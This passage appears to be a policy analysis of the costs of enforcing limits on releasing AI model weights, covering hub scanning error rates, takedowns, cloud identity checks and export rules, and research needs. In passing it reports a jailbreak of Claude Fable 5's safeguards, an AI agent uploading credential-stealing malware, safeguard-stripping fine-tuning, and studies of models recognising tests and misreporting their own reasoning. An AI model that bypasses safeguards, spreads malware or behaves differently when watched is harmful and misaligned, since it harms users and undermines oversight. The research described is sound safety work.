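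Suppose 24 attempts cost $50 in computing. Testing 3 million models would cost $150 million, and testing one would cost ten times the $5 that the hub in the earlier example earned by keeping it. A hub could avoid most of this expense by testing only large models or by charging developers for the test. Neither would stop it from flagging harmless models, since a model that helps a company find flaws in its own software will pass the same tests as one that helps an attacker. A low score isn't conclusive either, since a user with better prompts might get results that the hub did not.

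### Why most flags could be wrong

Because prohibited models would probably be rare, even an accurate check could be wrong most of the times it flagged something. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of all models that are in fact prohibited. Let s be the detection rate, the share of prohibited models that the check flags, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of permitted models that it wrongly flags. Correct flags then make up s·p of all models, and wrong flags make up f·(1 − p). The share of flagged models that are truly prohibited is

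s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

If a hub has 3 million models and 300 of them are prohibited, p is 1 in 10,000. A check with a detection rate of 95% would find 285 of the prohibited models. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 29,997 permitted models, so only 0.94% of the models it flagged would be prohibited. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would cut the number of permitted models flagged to about 300 and raise that share to 49%.

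A higher detection rate would barely change this. If a check found all 300 prohibited models but kept a false-positive rate of 1%, only 0.99% of the models it flagged would actually be prohibited. For about half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would need to be roughly as low as the share of all models that are prohibited.

A hub could wrongly flag fewer permitted models by requiring two checks to agree, but it would also miss more prohibited ones. If each check had a 1% false-positive rate and a 95% detection rate, and their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly flag only 0.01% of permitted models and detect about 90% of prohibited ones. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a model for testing a company's own defences might set off both a word search and a behavioural test for the same reason. If the hub instead removed a model whenever any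 one of five independent checks flagged it, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the combined false-positive rate would be 4.9%.

The hub could also test only models above a certain size. Suppose this leaves 30,000 models, including 290 of the 300 prohibited ones. A test with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would then flag about 276 prohibited models and 297 permitted ones, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. At $50 a model, testing would cost $1.5 million instead of $150 million. However, the ten prohibited models below the size limit might be compressed copies, which are the easiest for an ordinary user to run.

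Human review is more practical for new uploads than for the existing collection. At nearly 3,000 uploads a day, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 30 wrong flags daily. If each took an hour to resolve, four or five reviewers could keep up. A company owned by Nvidia could easily afford them, but the hub has little reason to hire them as long as it loses so little from a wrongful removal. The reviewers would also need better evidence than the check that produced the flag provides.

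The base rate depends on the rule. A limit on a few frontier models would prohibit those models and their close copies, perhaps a few hundred files. A rule against every model with its safeguards removed would cover thousands. A larger share of flags would be correct under the broader rule because it would prohibit more of the models on the hub.

### Measured error rates from malware scanning

The best measurements of how often automated checks on model files go wrong come from malware scanning. Some model files use a format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run when a user opens the file. Attackers can use these instructions to take over the user's computer, so hubs scan for suspicious ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares existing scanners with its own on a set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models.

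PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious model it could scan, but it also flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of harmless models, but it missed 8.4% of the malicious ones and could not process about a fifth of the collection. Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless models, which made it almost useless as a filter. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

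The older scanners make so many mistakes because they flag the mere presence of a risky function. DITTO uses a language model to examine what the function does in context, which raises the time per model from about 0.2 seconds to 4.2. At that speed, one laptop could still scan 3 million models in about five months.

The table applies three of these false-positive rates to the hub with 300 prohibited models, keeping the detection rate at 95%.

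| Scanner whose false-positive rate the check matches | Permitted models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| PickleScan (28.7%) | 861,000 | 0.03% |
| ModelScan (4.9%) | 147,000 | 0.2% |
| DITTO (0.7%) | 21,000 | 1.3% |

These rates may be too high for a typical upload, because the researchers deliberately included files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe or had not scanned. But malware is probably easier to identify than a dangerous capability, because a scanner can read the instructions in a file.

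Hugging Face's own labels show more realistically how a scanner performs in use. Of the popular pickle-based models that Qin and colleagues examined, 8,859 had a scan result from the hub, which had labelled 5,840 safe, marked 2,998 with a caution and called 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found them all harmless. Most were ordinary versions of a program for recognising objects in pictures. The unsafe label was therefore wrong every time it appeared, even though the hub had misapplied it to only about 0.24% of the scanned files. The formula predicts this result when malware is extremely rare among the files scanned.

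The way the hub combines its scanners' results contributes to the problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. As a result, harmless Keras models appeared unsafe if they contained a certain kind of custom layer. Malicious test files in another format, which none of the scanners supported, appeared safe.

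Faisal reported that the Malspark project scanned every public model on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, or about 1 in 650,000. That rate is a rough minimum, because a scan finds only the attacks it looks for. Users had downloaded the malicious models 2,428 times. All five were still online on 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face has since disabled them.

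The hub reacted faster to another campaign that week. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent uploaded models containing software that steals passwords and other credentials. The hub's scanners gave no warning about one of the uploads, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 pages involved on the day they appeared. The security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

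### What hubs have removed

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan in the summer of 2022. He had trained this language model on more than 130 million posts from an internet board known for extremism, and had used it to post there more than 30,000 times. According to Gorwa and Veale, the hub's chief executive said three days after the upload that the model could stay if its creator added warnings and switched off the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff later decided to block it completely, after they found no workable way to give access only to researchers, who could use such a model to study or detect abuse.

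A year later Hugging Face removed a model that appeared to imitate the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. It published only part of the complaint, so it isn't clear who made it. Staff justified the removal by citing the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face's policy forbids breaches of an applicable licence, so in that sense the model broke a rule. But the clause was broad enough to cover satire that Gorwa and Veale say many countries would consider legitimate. GitHub had received demands in 2021 to take down similar programs on the ground that they broke Chinese law, and had apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

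GitHub was less permissive about hacking tools. In the same year it deleted code showing how to exploit four flaws in Exchange, an email system made by its owner, Microsoft. Criminal groups were already exploiting the flaws. Security researchers objected strongly to the removal, because they normally publish such code for others to study once an update is available. GitHub continued to host Metasploit, a widely used toolkit that includes attack code reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule that focused on the use of its servers to deliver malware during attacks. A hub enforcing a limit on cyber-capable models would face the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers want many of the same tools.

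### What hubs have left up

In 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users had archived many of them and uploaded the copies to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media found about 5,000. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that some of these models were explicitly for making sexual images of celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy prohibits. They were still available more than a week after the first report. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, it removed only some of the models and did not ban the main uploaders. A spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it.

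The hub missed these models even though the technology to find them existed. Many of the files had explicit names, and anyone could find them with a public search tool. If the uploaders had copied the files unchanged, the hub could have identified every one at almost no expense by using a list of fingerprints from Civitai. It seems to have relied on other people to find the models. The episode also shows how quickly files can move to another site after one bans them.

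The AI Forensics audit of July 2026 covered apps as well as models. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps on Hugging Face in each of 14 categories, then had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these apps showed any sign of checking their output for prohibited material, and none checked what users submitted.

To learn what people used such apps for, the researchers published image-editing apps of their own. Visitors could submit a picture and a request but received only an error message. In one week the researchers gathered 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model classed 73% as sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

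Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their apps for sexual use, but the study's design does not support so strong a claim. They recorded no accounts or other identifying details, which protected users but left no way to tell whether a few people had sent many of the requests. Someone who received an error might also have tried again in different words. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the audit is good evidence that Hugging Face did little to enforce its ban on sexual images made without consent. The researchers sent the company their findings before publication and took account of some of its comments.

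Enforcing limits on an app also differs from enforcing them on a set of weights, because the hub runs many of these apps on its own machines and can filter their inputs and outputs or switch them off.

### Models without safeguards

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model whose page promoted it for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader, described as unrestricted, stayed up, according to 何. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that many similar models from other people also remained in November. In July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

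Hugging Face's policy prohibits content that attempts to generate code designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them. A model without safeguards will probably write such code, but it will also answer many other questions that the original would have refused. The hub could argue, then, that it removed the one model with an openly prohibited purpose and left general-purpose ones alone. An uploader can therefore keep a model online by describing it more blandly, without changing its weights.

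People who study or build these models disagree about what the hub should do. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepted that security professionals use such models to investigate weaknesses, but he saw a clear risk in giving them away. He thought Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, thought the possible benefits were too small to justify the risk. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wanted users to be able to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

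Whether the 6,500 models count as errors depends on what the rule prohibits. If it covers any model that lacks safeguards, the hub missed thousands that it could have found by searching its own tags. If it covers only models intended for attacks, removing all 6,500 would have been large-scale overblocking. Nobody has counted how many of them people use for harmful purposes.

Hubs already miss prohibited models and wrongly remove permitted ones, but outsiders have documented the misses much better. A journalist can search a hub for prohibited models, and an auditor can test them. Once a hub deletes a model, outsiders usually cannot examine it, and the uploader may not complain. By November 2023, Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests from governments and companies had only ten entries, and the hub had removed at least one model without publishing any request. The false alarms that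 researchers have measured carefully are mostly warning labels, which leave the file available. The larger number of known misses is therefore weak evidence that misses are more common. A hub facing heavy penalties might also behave quite differently from one that mostly acts on complaints.

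## What identity checks at cloud providers cost legitimate users

A cloud provider usually cannot see which model a customer has loaded, so it would have to enforce a release limit based on what it can learn about the customer. The usual tool is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a company verifies who a customer is before serving them. Banks have run these checks for decades, and governments have begun to ask companies that hold AI chips to run them too. For instance, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register let some advanced chips go to China only if the recipient ran "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using them remotely.

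### From a registration form to a refusal

Suppose a four-person company in Nairobi wants to rent two servers, with 16 chips in all, to adapt an open model to Swahili. The provider asks for the company's registration and address, the identity of whoever signs the contract, and the source of payment. It checks the answers against public registers or pays a verification firm to do so.

Next the provider looks for the customer's owners. Suppose two founders hold 30% each and an investment fund holds 40%. American banks generally have to identify each person who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer. If one investor owns half the fund, that person's indirect share is 20%, so a bank generally wouldn't have to identify them. A provider whose rule counted any foreign stake, however small, would have to check the fund's investors too, and would depend on the fund to name investors who may have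 asked for confidentiality.

The provider then screens all these names against lists of sanctioned people and companies. As with prohibited models, the targets are rare, so many of the matches are false alarms. If a provider with a million honest customers wrongly matches 0.5% of them, 5,000 customers have to prove that they are not the person or company on the list.

Checks continue after the provider accepts a customer. The provider can monitor how many chips the company uses and where its staff log in from, and it may ask questions if usage jumps suddenly or someone logs in from an unexpected country. Some rules also require the provider to report to the government. American banks must not tell customers about their suspicious activity reports, so people who lose an account often never learn why. A cloud rule with the same secrecy would make a wrongful refusal very hard to contest.

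### Who drops out

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, but few of them are trying to rent AI servers. Identity checks are more likely to exclude customers who lack the particular documents a provider accepts, such as a volunteer software project that has never registered as a legal entity, or a refugee with an expired passport.

Others have the documents but are too small to be worth checking. Suppose a business check costs $200 in staff time and database fees, and the provider keeps a fifth of what customers pay. A business that spends $50 a month earns the provider $120 a year, so the provider loses money on it in the first year even if the business is certain to be legitimate. If the business stays for two years, the provider makes $40, unless it has to repeat the check. A business that spends $1 million a year earns the provider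 $200,000, so the cost of the check hardly matters. In the terms used earlier for hubs, the cost of checking reduces b, the benefit of keeping the customer, before the provider considers the legal risk.

This argument is weaker for individuals, because software can compare a passport with a photograph for a few dollars or less. Most of the expense comes from checking companies with several layers of owners and reviewing names that the screening has flagged.

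Nationality is a harder obstacle because customers barred for it cannot fix the problem with better paperwork. A provider can also misjudge a customer's nationality, or decide it is easier to refuse all customers than to sort them by nationality.

### Banks that dropped whole groups

De-risking is the term banks use for closing the accounts of a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. A company that sends migrants' wages abroad might earn its bank a few thousand dollars a year. In 2012 HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and sanctions compliance. After that, a bank had reason to drop a money-transfer company even if it didn't think the company was dishonest.

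The World Bank surveyed governments, banks and money-transfer companies for its *Report on the G20 Survey on De-Risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015). Of the money-transfer companies that answered, 28% said they could no longer get bank accounts, as did 45% of the agents who worked for such companies. The true shares may be lower, because companies that had lost an account had more reason to reply. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border in 2018 and found that about 80% had limited or refused accounts for kinds of customers they considered high-risk, largely because those customers attracted closer regulatory oversight.

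The effect should be weaker at cloud providers than at these banks, because customers who rent AI chips often spend a lot and no cloud provider has paid a KYC penalty on the scale of HSBC's. The banking figures are therefore better evidence of which customers cloud providers would drop first than of how many they would drop.

### The 2024 plan to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity, and identify the owners of any company that signed up. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. A separate rule would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful in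 cyberattacks.

The identity check applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. It targeted foreign customers but was likely to affect Americans too, because providers had to collect enough information from every new customer to determine who was foreign. Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States and that criminals would use stolen identities. If both objections were right, the burden would have fallen mostly on honest foreign customers.

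The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the AI reporting duty. The proposal is now useful mainly for comparison with later rules that set a threshold.

### GitHub's blocks in sanctioned places

In July 2019, developers in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria found that GitHub had restricted their accounts to comply with American sanctions. They lost access to paid services and to private repositories, where people keep unpublished code, but could still use public repositories. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said the company had to impose the restrictions. He noted that users could regain access to a private project by making it public, but this was little help to people who needed to keep their code private.

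GitHub said it based access on where people were, not on their nationality. A location rule is easier to apply, since a service can estimate location from an internet address without seeing a passport, but it leads to different mistakes. An Iranian developer in Berlin could keep working, while a German visiting relatives in Tehran might lose access.

In January 2021 GitHub announced that the US Treasury had given it a licence to restore full service in Iran. Iranian developers, most of whom had not been accused of anything, had waited about eighteen months for that permission, and their government's conduct had never made it easier to get. GitHub could keep public code available throughout because the sanctions allowed it to treat some services differently from others, a partial option that Anthropic did not have in 2026.

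### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around one of Fable's safeguards. They used them to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

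Anthropic received the order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter did not detail the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

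Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

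Identity documents would not have solved the problem quickly. That same month Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it ask users "in certain circumstances" for a picture of a government-issued document, such as a driver's licence or passport. Gizmodo described an immediate backlash and thought the checks unlikely to bring Fable back. An ordinary American driver's licence doesn't show citizenship, and many Americans have no passport. A foreign passport doesn't settle a user's status under US export rules, which usually treat permanent residents like citizens.

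Business customers were also harder to check. Many reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, so Anthropic may see a company's account but not the employee behind a request. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool and automated agent that could call the models, and to map which foreign staff and contractors could reach them directly or indirectly. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Another law firm, Steptoe, said global firms might have to decide which lawyers could use which tools by citizenship instead of by role.

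These customers had done nothing to prompt the order. On 16 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and tech industries. Some of the people cut off were using the models to find and fix vulnerabilities, work that a rule against cyber misuse should disturb least.

Large American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. A government can quickly approve a hundred known organisations, but it cannot do the same for individual subscribers, even American citizens.

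Anthropic maintains that the shutdown did almost nothing for safety. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the episode. The new filter added as a repair blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

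Some of this loss of access came from haste rather than the identity check. With ninety days' notice, Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify their staff and individuals to provide documents, and many Americans would have kept their access. Foreign users and Americans without the right papers would still have lost theirs. The decision also fits the account of why banks drop whole groups of customers. Anthropic faced a serious legal penalty for serving one wrong person and had no quick way to tell people apart, so it cut off everyone.

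### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The next American measure gave companies more time and exempted small users. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in a third country. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position but does not fully reverse it.

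The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that an overseas data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt.

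"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so some 333 of them are enough.

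An operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts chips across "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources and balance work as one system. The requirement can also arise after the chips are sold. A data centre that starts with permitted customers and later gives covered customers access above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if its present operator had no part in the original purchase.

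| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving covered companies above the threshold must have a licence to continue |

The rule regulates computing, not publication, so a Chinese laboratory can still publish its weights and anyone can still download them. The rule also formally repeals an earlier control on the weights of certain closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created that control, but the government never enforced it.

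The rule's burdens are still informative because a release limit enforced through clouds would need much the same procedures. Data centres must investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places. The Nairobi company whose unnamed investor holds 20% would be a difficult case for a provider worried about its licence, even though that stake doesn't make the investor a parent company. The rule also applies mainly according to where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it rents, so it covers a Chinese drug company that rents 800 H100s to study proteins but not a Chinese shopping site's recommendation system. The drug company's supplier can apply for a licence, and officials will decide case by case.

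Some of the burden falls on people with no connection to China. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips will leak from those countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a Brazilian company may have to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American-owned competitor in Brazil can order without one.

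The only figure so far for the rule's commercial effect comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure doesn't measure harm to legitimate users, because much of that business may be what the rule was meant to stop, and a delayed contract may still go ahead under a licence.

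### Whether a high threshold protects small customers

Supporters of KYC for computing have a good reply to the banking comparison. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and colleagues, argues that cloud providers can help governments oversee AI, and that a rule confined to the largest users of computing would affect few customers. Banks have to check everyone who opens an account, but cloud providers already know from their billing how many chips each customer uses, so they could check only those above the threshold.

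The November threshold largely supports this. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost $1,900 an hour, or nearly $17 million a year. Students, hobbyists and most small companies never rent anywhere near that many chips. For the few customers who do, a $200 check or even a $20,000 investigation of their owners would add little to the bill.

How well the threshold protects small customers depends on whether the provider must count each customer's computing separately or add it all together. The rule's summary refers to computing supplied to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another, and Morrison Foerster lists this question among the main issues for public comment. If the provider counts each customer separately, it can ignore one with eight H100s. If it must count all covered customers together, a hundred such customers would exceed the limit, and the provider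 would need to know who owns even its small accounts. It might then find it simpler to refuse small customers with Chinese owners.

The threshold can also miss large customers who split their orders. A customer who wants 800 chips can rent 400 from each of two unconnected providers, and neither would see an order above the threshold. Governments could require providers to pool their records, but that would put honest customers' names and usage in a shared database because a few others might split their orders.

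A release limit raises a more basic difficulty, because using a published model takes far less computing than training one. Suppose the prohibited model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. Those chips score about 253,000 units, roughly 2% of the November threshold, so someone could run the model for a year without coming near that threshold.

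Training a large model takes far more computing than running a published one. With all 760 chips running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a developer would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which European Union law presumes systemic risk. A threshold near 760 chips can therefore catch a serious attempt to train such a model while sparing nearly everyone else, the use Heim, Egan and colleagues mainly had in mind. To catch people who merely run a published model, a government would have to lower the threshold about fiftyfold, and the Nairobi company, with its two servers, would then have to prove who owns it.

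## What academic and safety researchers would lose

A researcher who passes a cloud provider's identity check can rent chips, but a release limit may leave them with no model to run. Although some studies could use a developer's online service instead, others need the weights because the researcher has to examine the model's internals, retrain it, or run the exact same version years later.

### Why an online service is not enough

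*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what may come between a user's text and an online service's reply, including hidden instructions from the company, filters and web search. An outsider who gets an odd answer can't tell which of these caused it. A researcher with the weights can run the model without them, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and alter those numbers to see what happens.

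*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used open weights to test an assumption behind several plans for monitoring AI, that a model's account of its own reasoning reflects what it computed. Researchers interfered with the computation of eight models and compared the models' reports after a real change with their reports after a sham one. The difference was negligible in every model, even though a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, could detect the change. Nobody outside the company could have made the change or run the probe on a model available only as an online service. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

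A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found that all of them distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their layers. Outsiders mostly have to judge a closed model by what it writes. The paper cites an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

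Researchers can find out whether a model's safeguards survive further training only by training it further. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each attack on each model. They considered only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model failed against at least one attack, scoring above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they choose which data and methods to allow, while an attacker with the weights faces no such restrictions.

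Because users can train refusals away, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

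In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Every 50 training steps, they added a step that made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a twentyfold improvement, but it is still only about 0.01% of the tokens the model had trained on, so an attacker could easily train on that much text.

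Both teams trained their own models, which a limit on publishing weights would not have prevented, but the limit would have made it harder to let others attack the results. O'Brien and colleagues published a set of models for further study, including an unfiltered one for comparison. A hub that tested for hazardous biology might well remove the unfiltered model. Few researchers could afford to try the method on a frontier model unless a developer gave them one. If the method does work at that scale, it could make some capable models safe enough to publish, so a limit that slowed this research might last longer than it needed to.

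Researchers can repeat an experiment only if the model stays the same, and companies often change or retire their models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can run the test on them again.

Five of the 21 models in *TamperBench* were versions of Llama 3 that other teams had strengthened against tampering. Because those teams had published their weights, Hossain and colleagues could attack the exact models, and all five defences failed. Papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers have found that the best withstand several hundred, so independent checks make a large difference. Reproducing the training, however, also takes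 the original data and code, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges.

### How much research uses open models

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to model weights. About 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it; some did more than one. In a comparison set of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts. Because the 258 papers were selected for needing weights, the percentages show what researchers do with weights but not how often they need them.

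For safety research, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* gives a more direct figure. It draws on yearly reviews of the field and covers 330 papers whose models could be identified. Nine in ten used at least one open-weight model, with 25.8% using only open models and 64.2% using both open and closed ones. Another 8.2% used only closed services. Among the most cited papers, the share using only open models fell to 12.9%, but the share using both rose to 72%. A language model assigned the labels, and some papers that used an open model may not have needed one.

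The need is clearest in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, more than any other subject.

American researchers use Chinese models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED analyzed more than 5,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference and found more than 60 by US authors that used Alibaba's Qwen models. That is a small share, and some of those authors could have switched to another model, but a block on Chinese weights would have interrupted work unrelated to distillation or cyberattacks.

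If a release limit covered only a handful of the most dangerous models, researchers would probably lose little in its first year. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* judged that only 13 of 477 contributions (2.7%) needed a frontier model for their main result. Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues looked at had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

Researchers could lose more later if the threshold stayed fixed. A model at the 2026 frontier may be an ordinary research tool by 2029, but a rule based on 2026 capabilities would still cover it. Results from small models can also fail to hold for larger ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression made the missing knowledge only three times as hard to restore as filtering did. The factor reached 20 only at a billion parameters, and nobody knows what it would be at a trillion.

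### What gated access adds

Gated access would let some researchers keep working with models that the public could not download. What they could do would depend on whether they received the weights or only an account. A researcher who downloads the weights can do everything described above, even if access is later withdrawn, but so can anyone they give a copy to. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. A government that considered a model too dangerous to publish would therefore be reluctant to let even approved researchers download it.

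An account on a company's service is easier to control than a copy of the model's weights, and some companies already run access programmes for researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) points to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 of credit and reviewed applications once a quarter, so an application waits about six weeks on average for review, which is a long time for a student with a six-month project. The programmes mainly make the ordinary service cheaper and don't supply weights.

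The company or its government can also restrict who holds an account. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check nationality, so a Canadian doctoral student in an American laboratory and an American colleague would both have lost access for nineteen days. With nationality checks, only the Canadian would have lost it. Researchers who asked either model the same questions every morning would have had a gap in their data. Fable also came back with an extra filter, so its later answers might not have been comparable with the earlier ones.

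Terms of service also create a problem for safety researchers, because companies commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, and testing safeguards requires trying to bypass them. A company may suspend a researcher's account mid-study because it objects to the research or because an automated system has mistaken the researcher for an attacker. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines avoid this risk because they don't need an account.

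### Promises not to punish testers

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. It also proposed that companies promise not to suspend those people's accounts, with someone outside the company helping to decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

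The proposal led to further voluntary schemes. In 2025 many of the same researchers called for standard reports of AI flaws and for disclosure programmes that would protect the people who filed them. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a template promise for AI testing. Such promises bind only the companies that make them, and a company can interpret "good faith" narrowly. They also give testers no new access, so a researcher who needs to retrain a model still has to find its weights.

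### When the law requires access

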